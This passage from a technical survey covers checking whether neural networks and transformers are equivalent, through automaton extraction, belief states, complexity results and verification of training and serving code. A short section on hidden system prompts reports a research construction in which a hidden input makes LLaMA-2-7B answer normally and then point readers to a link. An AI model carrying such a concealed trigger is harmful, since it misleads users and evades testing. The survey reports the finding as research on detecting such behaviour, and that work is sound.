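Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a target with n states needs at most n equivalence queries. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) states that the total running time is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample. For a neural network, a membership query requires just one run of the network. The equivalence query is the hard part because it is the question we want L* to help answer.

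### Extraction from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) were, as far as they knew, the first to apply L* to a given recurrent network, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. In place of the equivalence query, they compared the proposed automaton with another approximate model of the network, which they built by dividing the network's possible states into regions and treating each region as one state. When the two models disagreed on a sequence, they ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the sequence was a counterexample. Otherwise a region contained states that behaved differently, so they split it and continued.

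Every counterexample found this way is real, but the two models can agree with each other and still both differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee equivalence.

The method was tested on GRUs and LSTMs, two common designs of recurrent network. For each of seven small benchmark languages, whose automata have at most five states, it recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. In another test, on 54 networks trained to imitate randomly generated automata, it recovered the exact automaton in 36 cases.

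Balanced brackets were harder, because no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. Each proposed automaton was correct up to some depth, and a counterexample usually made the next one correct one level deeper. The method reached depth 8, and the resulting automata matched the networks on 99.98% of the training examples. L* got no further than depth 2 or 3 when random sampling replaced the equivalence query.

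The search also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM classified email addresses correctly on all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Within three minutes L* had produced an automaton with 134 states, but even that automaton did little better than chance on the training examples. A network can therefore classify every test example for a simple language correctly without being equivalent to any small automaton.

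L* needs a finite alphabet. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that instead learns from recorded runs of a network and can handle inputs that are lists of numbers.

### Probably approximately correct guarantees

Random sampling can replace the equivalence query without any access to the inside of the network. The learner draws random inputs and accepts the proposed automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, draw

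n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

samples for the i-th equivalence query, where ε is the tolerated share of disagreements and δ the tolerated risk of accepting an automaton that exceeds it.

To derive the formula, suppose a proposed automaton disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of the inputs. The probability that n independent samples all miss the disagreements is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). With n(i) samples, this last bound equals δ/2ⁱ. Over all the queries, the total probability of such a miss is at most δ(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = δ.

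With ε and δ both at 0.001, the first query needs about 7,600 samples and the tenth about 13,800. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network. The result is called probably approximately correct (PAC), where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

The guarantee covers only the distribution the samples come from. If every sample has at most a hundred inputs, L* will accept the parity machine as equivalent to the machine that differs from it only after a thousand inputs. The guarantee still holds because the two machines agree on every sample that could have been drawn.

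Da Silva and Yovine showed that the choice of inputs can greatly change the automaton learned from a network. They studied a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. An existing method, which treats every unbalanced string as rejected without running the network on it, produced an automaton with two states. When da Silva and Yovine also ran the network on unbalanced strings, the learned automaton had 53 states, because the transformer accepted some of those strings.

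### Learning automata from large language models

In August 2026, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco applied L* with PAC sampling to four large language models from the Qwen3 family, two with 4 billion weights and two with 30 billion, in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*. They asked each model for a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation, and allowed only digits, a minus sign, a point and the letter e. A nine-state automaton describes the number format. For each membership query, they checked whether the model gave the string a probability above zero.

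The answer depends on the generation settings. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. When k was 40,000 or less, out of about 150,000 tokens, every run either exceeded nine states or reached the 500-second time limit. With a higher k or no top-k limit, nine runs ended with an automaton that passed the PAC test at ε = δ = 0.001. All nine automata were wrong because they accepted strings that are not valid numbers.

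This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows disagreement on one sample in a thousand. Iturbide and colleagues repeated one run with both parameters at 0.0001. It produced the correct nine-state automaton but took 419 seconds instead of about 40. They could confirm the result because the correct automaton was easy to work out. With no limit on tokens, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model can produce every number in the format. The automaton therefore describes the format and would be the same for any model.

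The recommended settings are more informative about the model itself, but the method failed under them. For the newer of the two larger models, L* learned an automaton that rejects everything, and the PAC test accepted it. The model could produce a small set of answers, apparently fewer than 100, but the random samples never included one.

Iturbide and colleagues then tested which beginnings of numbers each model could produce, and obtained small automata that matched the most common answers. In 3,000 attempts, one model produced only 1.23e-1 and another only 6.28e-1.

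For very short outputs, one can calculate the probabilities directly instead of sampling. Iturbide and colleagues asked one of the smaller models for a number between −1 and 1 and followed every possible output up to four symbols. The probability of a negative number was zero. This result is exact, but only for that prompt, those settings and that maximum length.

### Merging histories that predict the same future

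We can also compare a network with a small machine by looking for the machine's states inside the network. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others developed to study the limits of prediction, defines these states. It treats two histories as equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after either one. Merging equivalent histories gives the causal states, which are the states of the smallest machine that predicts as well as possible. For random processes, causal states are the counterpart of residual behaviours.

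Many of the experiments use hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and write a symbol at each move. Someone who sees only the symbols can keep track of how likely each hidden state is. This list of probabilities is the belief state. If the current belief is η and the next symbol is x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

where T(x) is the same kind of matrix as in Tzeng's test and 1 is a column of ones.

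*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 1 and that a random bit comes next. If the second symbol is then 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

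The probability that the next symbol is 0 is now 1/2, the same as before the observer had seen anything. But the two belief states differ in the probability that the next two symbols are 00, which was 1/6 at the start and is now zero. A machine that predicts this process perfectly must therefore distinguish some histories that give the same next-symbol probabilities.

A process with few hidden states can have infinitely many belief states. Mess3, for example, has three hidden states and three symbols, but its infinitely many belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, so no finite automaton can predict it perfectly.

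### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3. They recorded its activations, the 64 numbers it computes at each position in its final layer, and found the linear formula that best converts them into belief states. The converted activations closely reproduced the fractal. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong sequences, the pattern disappeared, so the linear formula was not creating it.

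In another process, every third bit shows whether the two random bits before it differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely followed the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Differences in next-symbol probabilities explained the distances between representations much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers found the belief states only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

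These processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, a 2026 paper, extended the work to ordinary text, which a language model wrote while a hidden Markov chain influenced its content. It reports that transformers also learn belief states in this setting, but that the ring shape predicted for the hidden variable was not the dominant pattern.

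In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six existing language models without training them further. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear formulas recovered the belief states in every case, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 in the best layer. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that carried the belief state. Predictions remained about as good when the replacement was appropriate but became much worse when it was an unrelated belief, which suggests that the models use this information.

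Even so, the language models were not equivalent to the ideal predictor. For a typical process, the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The smallest model sometimes did no better than a predictor that uses only one letter. A model's activations often contained enough information for better predictions than the model gave, so finding accurate belief states inside a model does not show that its outputs are accurate.

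These results do not establish even an approximate bisimulation between a network and the ideal predictor. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that nearby belief states must give similar predictions, but R² measures only the average fit on a sample of positions. A high R² doesn't limit the error at any one position or show that the network updates its states correctly after every possible sequence. Shai and colleagues say they did not test how their network performs the update.

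A network can also make the right predictions without this internal pattern. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It perfectly predicts the process that has 36 belief states, but no linear formula recovers those states from its activations.

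## Two transformers treated as state machines

A transformer's predictions depend only on the text it has received, so the text can serve as its state. Two transformers can therefore be compared without finding any states inside them. Treated this way, each transformer is a finite machine that is easy to describe but has far too many states to list.

### The text as the state

Let K be the size of the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The state machine then has these parts:

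- A state x is a text of at most K tokens, and the start state is the empty text.
- An input i is the next token.
- The transition function adds i to the end of x and, if the result has more than K tokens, removes the oldest one.
- The output o(x) lists the probability that the model gives each token of coming next.

Even a token that a program picks at random counts as an input here, so the machine itself is deterministic. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the random choice as part of the machine. The result is a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities.

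They trained a tiny example transformer with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 non-empty texts of up to three tokens, so they could run the model on each one and record the full table of transition probabilities. At most two entries in each row can be above zero. From 011, for instance, the chain can move only to 110 or 111. For two models this small, comparing the tables would show whether the models are equivalent.

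The machine also includes the rule for handling texts longer than the context window. Zekri and colleagues drop the oldest token, while *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) allows any rule that replaces a long prompt with a shorter one. A service might also summarise the early part of a conversation or refuse to continue it. Two services that run the same model with different rules are different machines, although they behave differently only when a conversation exceeds the window.

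### What two transformers have to agree on

Suppose two transformers have the same vocabulary, the same window and the same rule for long texts. Any sequence of tokens then leads both machines to the same text. Pairing each text with itself therefore satisfies the successor condition for a bisimulation, which leaves only the condition on outputs. The transformers are equivalent exactly when they give the same probabilities after every text that fits the window. Checking this means comparing two functions on a finite set, much as with feedforward networks.

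Small errors do not build up in this comparison. If the two models' probabilities differ by at most η after every text, the same pairing is an approximate bisimulation with precision η. In a recurrent network or a state-space layer, by contrast, the states of the two systems can diverge even when both receive the same inputs.

The guarantee applies only while both models receive the same tokens. When each model continues its own text, a single differing token puts them in different states, and their later predictions may have little in common. If a shared source of random numbers makes both models pick the same token with probability 0.999 after any shared text, the chance that they write the same 1,000 tokens is only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

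Models with different vocabularies do not have the same inputs, so one would have to convert each model's token probabilities into character probabilities and then compare the models character by character.

### How many states there are

For a vocabulary and a window of 128,000 tokens each, the number of full-length texts is

128,000¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁵³⁷²³

or about 10^654,000. Shorter texts add less than a thousandth of one percent. Models with small windows already have huge numbers of states. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries in the transition table at about 10⁹⁶³². They contrast this with the 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of its training text.

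Two models with the same vocabulary and window have the same number of states, even if one has 7 billion weights and the other has 7 trillion. The weights determine the output function o and stay fixed while the model runs. Training changes the weights, so each training step produces a different machine with the same set of states.

The weights of the smaller model fit into 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but they describe a table with 10^654,000 rows. The merging procedure is fast relative to the number of rows, which doesn't help someone who has only the weights and can't write out the table.

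### How far the states could merge

The minimal machine might be smaller, because it merges all texts that lead to identical behavior from then on. A model that used only the last three tokens would need only about 2 × 10¹⁵ states, whatever its window. But merging can also have little effect. Suppose a model converts two tokens into the same list of numbers, so that exchanging them never changes a prediction. The number of full-length texts that need separate states then falls by 63%, to 127,999¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰, which is still about 10^654,000.

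One theorem suggests that no merging occurs at all. A transformer derives its prediction from a list of numbers that it computes at the last token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, this list is different for every text that fits the window. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, random starting weights, training by gradient descent and smooth functions in place of ReLU. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions.

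The proof first takes two different texts. The squared distance between their final lists is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. It cannot be zero everywhere, because some choices of weights copy the first token where the texts differ to the last position. Random starting weights therefore give the two texts the same list with probability zero.

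A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but outside a set of weights with zero volume, it cannot collapse a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. The result therefore still holds after training, and it holds for all pairs of texts at once because there are finitely many pairs.

The transformer then multiplies the final list by a matrix and applies softmax. With random weights and a vocabulary larger than the list, this step almost always turns different lists into different probabilities. So in exact arithmetic, no two texts would be equivalent, and the minimal machine would be as large as the original.

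Rounding undermines this conclusion. A list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ values, so huge numbers of full-length texts must share the same one. Two texts that share a list may still not be equivalent, because the model still has access to the tokens where they differ and may give different predictions after some later input. The easiest texts to merge are two full-length texts that differ only in their oldest token. The next input removes that token from both, so they are equivalent if the model makes the same prediction for both before that input.

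Nobody knows how many texts merge in an actual language model. Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs of texts in six models and found no two with the same final list. The smallest distances were far above 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a match. But billions of pairs are a tiny share of all possible pairs, and the sampled texts did not fill a 128,000-token window with arbitrary symbols.

One could also reduce the number of states by considering only meaningful contexts, as *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) proposes, since few words can sensibly follow any given text. If ten tokens were plausible at each step, about 10^128,000 full-length texts would remain. A proof for these texts would also be weaker, because the two models could still differ in any way on the excluded texts, including strange inputs designed to make a model misbehave.

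### Controllability and observability

A minimal linear system is controllable, meaning that inputs can steer its state anywhere, and observable, meaning that its state can be determined from its outputs. Several researchers have asked whether language models have these properties.

The machine above is trivially controllable because a user can reach any text by typing it, so there are no unreachable states to remove. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) considers a harder case, in which the model writes tokens of its own and the user can only influence it with prompts. A classifier that ultimately depends on human judgement groups complete sentences into equivalence classes, which the paper calls meanings. Under the paper's assumptions about a well-trained model, suitable prompts can steer a chatbot to any meaning. A skilled adversary could exploit this, but the designer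 can change how the chatbot picks tokens so that it avoids undesirable states.

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, turn to observability. (The "feelings" of the title are internal processes that never show in the output, which fit a dictionary definition that the paper applies partly in jest.) They write the model as

x′ = Ax + bu

y = φ(x)

u = π(y)

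where x is the text in the window, φ is the transformer and π picks a token from its output y. The matrix A moves every token one place along, which drops the oldest, and b puts the new token u at the end. The first equation has the form of a linear system, so everything complicated about the model is in φ.

A system is reconstructible if its outputs determine its current state, whereas observability concerns its starting state. Liu and colleagues prove that a language model is reconstructible once it has written as many tokens as its window holds. By then, the window contains only tokens that the user has seen. With a window of three tokens, a user who sees the model write "the cat sat" knows the whole state, even without knowing the original prompt.

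The original prompt may be impossible to recover from the model's output. For example, a model that always writes "the" produces the same output for every prompt. But if the user can also see the prompt, there is nothing left to recover, and Liu and colleagues call the model observable. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, describes the result as showing that only one internal trajectory is compatible with the visible tokens. The internal activations are a function of the text, so someone who has the model can compute them.

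The result depends on the model passing only tokens from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues show that a model that instead feeds back a list of real numbers may be neither observable nor reconstructible.

Observability concerns a single model whose function φ is known. It means that no information about the state is missing, so comparing two observable models only requires comparing their φ. It does not establish that the models are equivalent, because they can still compute different functions.

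### Hidden system prompts

Many providers place instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. If the user cannot see these instructions, part of the state is hidden. Liu and colleagues represent the hidden part as an extra variable s, which may stay constant or change as the model generates text.

They measured how much of this variable a user could infer in GPT-2 and in LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. For a given user prompt, they tried many values of s and let the model write up to 100 tokens, always picking the most probable next token. They then looked for the largest group of these hidden values that led to identical text.

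| Hidden variable | Largest group in GPT-2 | Largest group in LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | about 35% | about 20% |
| A fixed list of numbers that need not match a token | about 70% | about 15% |
| A memory of the previous output, with an unknown setting | about 80% | about 30% |

A better user prompt can reveal much more. Liu and colleagues optimised the prompt to make GPT-2's responses differ as much as possible between hidden tokens. The largest group shrank to 1% of the 1,000 hidden tokens they tested, but still contained more than one token.

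They also constructed a hidden list of numbers for LLaMA-2-7B that does not visibly change the model's output at first. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, the model began with its usual harmless explanation, then directed the reader to a link. Finding such a list took less than ten minutes on older graphics processors. As with the parity machine that changes its behaviour after a thousand inputs, a test that stops before the change will not detect it.

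These experiments treat only the chosen tokens as outputs. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that if users saw the exact probabilities, two different hidden texts would almost always give different outputs straight away. As with Milner's boxes, whether two systems are equivalent depends on what counts as an output.

In a proof of equivalence, the system prompt is part of the start state, so two services with the same weights but different prompts can be different machines.

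### A transformer that counts

There are too many states to list, but a cleverer method might still check whether two transformers are equivalent. Complexity theory shows that for some kinds of transformer, no method is fast in every case.

Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with unique-hard attention, which copies information from only the position with the highest score instead of averaging over many positions. If several positions are tied, it takes either the leftmost or the rightmost. These transformers accept or reject texts, and two are equivalent if they accept the same ones. Deciding whether two of them are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete.

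The difficulty comes from the ability of a small transformer to check a long count. Bergsträßer and colleagues give an example with a four-bit counter, in which the transformer accepts only words that begin like this:

0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b#

The numbers in the word must keep increasing by one up to 1111. Each block has four bits, a letter and the marker #. At each marker, attention finds the nearest earlier marker and compares the two sets of bits. The new number is one higher if a single 0 becomes a 1, every bit to its right changes from 1 to 0, and every bit to its left stays the same. The step from 0101 to 0110 passes. Another attention step checks that neighbouring letters form an allowed pair, such as a followed by b.

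Every accepted word has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. An N-bit counter gives 2ᴺ blocks, but the transformer needs only a few more operations for each extra bit. With 20 bits, the shortest accepted word has about 23 million symbols.

The words can be even longer if the counter restarts at 0000 after reaching 1111. Each full count is then one row of a table, and the counter value gives the column. Attention can find the most recent earlier block with the same counter value, which is the cell in the same column of the previous row. The transformer can therefore check rules about neighbouring cells both within a row and within a column.

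Such rules can check a Turing machine's computation, with one row recording the machine's whole memory and the next row recording it one step later. Bergsträßer and colleagues use a machine that treats 2ⁿ memory cells as the digits of a binary number and counts from all zeros to all ones. This takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps, and each step adds a row. For n = 4 there are at least 65,536 rows, and for n = 10 more than 10³⁰⁸. The transformer's size grows only polynomially in n.

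The length of the shortest accepted word is thus doubly exponential. On any shorter text, this transformer gives the same answer as one that rejects everything. The size of the smallest equivalent finite automaton is also doubly exponential, because an automaton that accepts anything must accept some word with fewer letters than it has states. Automata are easy to compare, but these would be too large to write down.

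Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that equivalence is hard in general by showing that the rows can encode any problem in EXPSPACE. The transformer accepts some word exactly when the encoded problem has a solution. A fast equivalence test could therefore solve the problem by comparing this transformer with one that rejects everything.

They also give a method that always works, given exponential memory. It translates each transformer into a formula of temporal logic, which can express statements such as "every b comes directly after an a". Because unique-hard attention copies numbers instead of averaging them, only a limited set of values can occur in the computation. The translation uses one formula for each possible value at each layer, so the final formula is exponentially long. A known algorithm then compares the two transformers' formulas.

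### Precision and text length

Other transformers can be even harder to compare. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a transformer accepts any text at all. A transformer accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that always rejects, so deciding equivalence is at least as hard as answering their question.

Their transformers use hardmax attention, which averages over all positions tied for the highest score, and receive each position's number as part of the input. The proof again uses a table of symbols, this time with one cell in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The transformer can work out the row and column of every symbol from the position numbers, then find the neighbours of each cell and check them.

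A table of this shape can record a computation of any length, with more memory available at every step. The transformer can therefore accept exactly the records of a program that halts. This makes the question undecidable, for the same reason as in the proof about recurrent networks.

Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem stays undecidable even when precision is limited to a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the text length. That is enough to store the position numbers, which is all the construction needs. For example, the positions in a text of a million symbols fit into 20 bits.

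The problem becomes decidable when the transformers compute with a fixed number of bits. If such a transformer accepts any text at all, it accepts one of at most exponential length. Any longer text contains a stretch that one can remove without changing the result, because fixed-precision attention can distinguish only a limited number of cases. This bound does not apply to the transformers of Bergsträßer and colleagues, whose attention can select the most recent match.

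The table summarizes these results. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in NEXPTIME if the proof may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

| Attention and precision | Text length | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, unlimited precision | Unlimited | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
| Hardmax, logarithmic precision | Unlimited | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
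| Softmax or hardmax, fixed precision, position pattern that repeats | Unlimited | Does it accept any text? | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed precision, any position pattern | Unlimited | Does it accept any text? | Decidable, at least as hard as NEXPTIME |
| Any class that includes the hardmax transformers of the first row | At most n | Does it accept any text? | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unique-hard | Unlimited | Do two accept the same texts? | EXPSPACE-complete |

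The row for limited length has two entries because the problem's difficulty depends on how one measures its size. If a limit of n counts as n symbols, checking a proposed text takes polynomial time, and the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in digits, 128,000 counts as only six symbols but allows a far longer text, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

When the question is whether two models are equivalent, the short proof is for "no" rather than "yes", as in the coNP-complete problem for feedforward networks. That proof is a text on which the two models differ, and finding one may require searching 10^654,000 candidates.

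### From worst cases to actual models

A limited window makes equivalence decidable in principle and removes some of the hardest examples. For n = 5, the counting transformer accepts no word with fewer than 4 billion symbols. A model with a 128,000-token window could never receive a word that long, so within its window it would be equivalent to a model that always rejects. However, the problem is still NP-hard for texts of limited length, and the known general methods may take exponential time.

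The theorems also concern idealised models. Language models use softmax attention, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their undecidability results hold for it. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that Sälzer and others extended undecidability to softmax in 2026, for transformers without position encodings whose precision is finite but has no fixed limit. Bergsträßer and colleagues' own EXPSPACE result is for unique-hard attention, and it holds at fixed precision if the computer always does the arithmetic in the same order. They leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can describe such long counts.

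A worst-case result does not show that trained models are hard to compare, because the difficult cases are transformers deliberately designed to contain large, exact counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence on whether transformers can learn such compact constructions as mixed. They suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode large counters and might therefore be easier to verify.

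The paper gives one example of a restricted class. If every attention layer looks only at earlier positions and always takes the leftmost match, the transformer can no longer find the previous block of a count in the way the construction requires. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is in NEXPTIME, and the known method can still take exponential time. This improves on EXPSPACE only if the two complexity classes differ, as most researchers believe. More useful classes of transformers would have to be both easier to check and close to the models people use.

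Undecidability also does not rule out incomplete methods, which never give a wrong answer but sometimes give none. One such method matches the weights of two models through known symmetries, and it does not depend on the number of texts. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose adapting established verification techniques to transformers, including symbolic methods, which handle large sets of states at once. They present this as a challenge for the field and say that current tools largely cannot handle transformers.

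### Tools and external memory

Many systems built on language models can also search the web, run programs, or save notes and read them later, so the text in the window is no longer the whole state. If a model can write to a file and read it after the original text has left the window, the file's contents are also part of the state. A one-gigabyte file has about 10^2,400,000,000 possible contents, and each can occur with any text in the window, so the file contributes far more states than the window does.

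One way to compare systems that use tools is to treat everything a tool returns as input and compare only the models. If the models are equivalent in this sense, exchanging them cannot change how the whole system behaves with any given tool, as long as random choices are made the same way. The other way is to count the tools as part of the machines, which is necessary when the tools differ, for example when one system stores exact notes and the other stores summaries. Soatto and colleagues did not analyse systems that retrieve documents, but they say the control-theoretic framework makes such systems easy to include.

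Including the tools can also bring back undecidability. A model with a limited window and unlimited external memory can act like a Turing machine, which is a finite set of rules with an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all such systems. If the memory has a fixed size and nothing else can change it, the combined machine is finite again. A search engine does not meet this condition because its index changes between queries. Two identical models that send it the same query an hour apart may receive different answers, so a proof must fix the index or treat each answer as a new input.

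## Two programs that run the same large model

There are so many possible texts that comparing two unrelated transformers on every input is impractical. Often, though, developers only need to know whether two programs run the same transformer with the same weights. One may be a simple version written for a single processor, and the other a fast version that divides the work among thousands. Researchers have proved such pairs equivalent for models with hundreds of billions of weights. However, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the results of their calculations.

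### Dividing one training step among thousands of processors

Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of GPUs (graphics processors). Developers divide the work in three main ways. Data parallelism gives different training examples to different groups of GPUs, tensor parallelism splits individual arrays of numbers across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. The GPUs then have to exchange and combine their partial results.

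Suppose a layer has to compute 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26. One GPU computes 6, another computes 20, and they add the two. If the program leaves out the addition, the GPUs continue with 6 and 20 instead of 26. If it adds up results from too many GPUs, the total includes numbers from a different training example.

Such bugs are common. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of three training systems had 25 to 28 bugs related to dividing the work. With many of these bugs, training seems normal while the program updates the weights incorrectly. Comparing the results with a single-GPU run does not help much, because one GPU cannot train the full-sized model. Rounding also causes small differences between correct programs, which can hide a real error.

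The program TrainVerify therefore checks the plan before training starts. The plan describes every calculation and every exchange between GPUs in one training step. TrainVerify tries to prove that, for every input, the plan gives the same results as running that step on a single imaginary GPU of unlimited size.

### How TrainVerify proves a plan correct

TrainVerify first turns both descriptions into computation graphs. In each graph, the nodes are operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and the edges are the arrays of numbers that pass between them. Both graphs include the model's predictions, the backward calculation of how to adjust each weight, the adjustment itself, and measurements such as the training error.

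It then replaces the numbers in the arrays with symbols that stand for any real numbers. In the example above, the single GPU computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, while the two GPUs compute r₁ = a₁b₁ and r₂ = a₂b₂ and add them. The weights are symbols too, so the proof holds for all possible weights.

TrainVerify also needs a record, called the lineage, of which pieces correspond. The record may show that two smaller arrays join end to end to form a larger one, or that they must be added together. The training framework nnScaler works out these relations when it divides the work, and TrainVerify keeps them for the proof.

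The arrays still contain far too many symbols, so TrainVerify next shrinks them. Most operations apply one formula many times. For example, every entry in the product of two matrices is a row multiplied by a column, so checking one entry is enough. TrainVerify searches for the smallest array sizes that fit together and keep each operation intact. The rows and columns in a matrix product cannot shrink to length one, because there would be no addition left to check. Lu and colleagues prove that equivalence for the small arrays implies equivalence for the full-sized ones. Their proof relies on the regular structure of most operations, and they treat exceptions, such as looking up the list of numbers for a token, separately.

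A formula for a whole model would be too long even with tiny arrays. TrainVerify therefore cuts both graphs into stages, at points where the lineage relates an array in one graph to arrays in the other. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs correspond and proves that the outputs do too. If every stage passes, the complete graphs are equivalent. TrainVerify can check many stages at once, because each check may assume that the earlier stages will pass. If any stage fails, the equivalence of the complete graphs remains unproved.

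Within a stage, TrainVerify simplifies the two formulas and checks whether they are then identical. If this does not show whether they are equal, it passes them to Z3, a general solver for logical and arithmetic problems. When the formulas are not equal, TrainVerify can report numbers for which they differ.

The proof covers one training step, but it extends to a whole training run in the same way as a bisimulation, with the weights as the states and the training examples as the inputs. If a step always takes matching weights to matching weights, the two programs' weights match after any number of steps in exact arithmetic. This assumes that each GPU correctly applies the rule for updating its weights, which TrainVerify represents only in simplified form.

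### Plans for 405 and 671 billion weights

Lu and colleagues verified plans for two families of language models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The checks ran on machines with 48 processor cores and a terabyte of memory.

| Model | Weights | GPUs in the plan | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 7.5 hours |
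| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 47 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 31 hours |

Llama 3 405B took longer to verify than the larger DeepSeek-V3 671B. TrainVerify shrinks the arrays, so their original size hardly affects the time, which depends mainly on the number of layers and on how finely the plan divides the work. The Llama plan has about twice as many layers and four times as many GPUs as the DeepSeek plan. The DeepSeek plan only approximates the official one, because nnScaler could not express the same division of work.

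A successful proof rules out four kinds of bug:

- missing or wrong exchanges between GPUs;
- exchanges within the wrong group of GPUs;
- operations that the plan splits incorrectly;
- training errors or weight adjustments that the plan scales by the wrong factor.

It also shows that the operations run in a valid order, though not necessarily the most efficient one. It does not cover bugs in how a program manages its memory.

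To test this, Lu and colleagues recreated 14 real bugs in plans for Llama 3 8B, and TrainVerify caught each one within a minute. It also found two new kinds of error in nnScaler. In one, the plan split a text among several GPUs but did not split the table of token positions to match, so each GPU treated its part as the beginning of a text.

TrainVerify assumes that the single-GPU description is correct. It makes the same assumption about the kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU, and about the software that sends data between GPUs. Users can also exempt deliberate shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts, and training systems often limit the choice to experts on certain machines. If a user allows this limit, TrainVerify replaces it with the exact calculation before comparing the graphs,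 so the proof does not cover the limit's effect.

Other parts of training still require tests. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training data, the kernels, the saved files and the final model. Where rounding doesn't affect the result, the system requires an exact match. For the numbers that determine the weight adjustments, it first measures how much they vary between two runs of the same program and between two levels of precision. A check fails if the error is more than four times the larger variation, so a bug with a smaller effect would pass. The system found 61 problems in three training frameworks with five models, and 32 of them were silent.

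### Comparing two programs that serve a model

Different programs can also run the same trained model. Two such programs are the libraries HuggingFace Transformers, which has reference versions of many models, and vLLM, which runs them quickly for many users. They may organise the same calculation differently. In GPT-2, for example, the rows of a weight matrix in one library are the columns in the other. For attention, vLLM uses one large kernel instead of several operations.

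*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a tool that compares two programs running the same large model. There is no record of which parts of the two programs correspond, so EMERGE has to find the matches. It runs both programs on the same input and stores the value of every array. It also combines their computation graphs into an e-graph, which groups operations that have equal results.

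At first, only the matching inputs and weights share a group. If two operations are of the same kind and their corresponding inputs share groups, their results must be equal, so EMERGE merges their groups. One merge often makes another possible further along the graph. The merging procedure for state machines instead starts with large groups and splits them when it finds a difference.

Merging stops where the versions use different operations. EMERGE then looks for results in different groups whose stored values agree within a tolerance of 10⁻², and tries to explain the agreement with a rewrite rule. One rule it found for GPT-2 is

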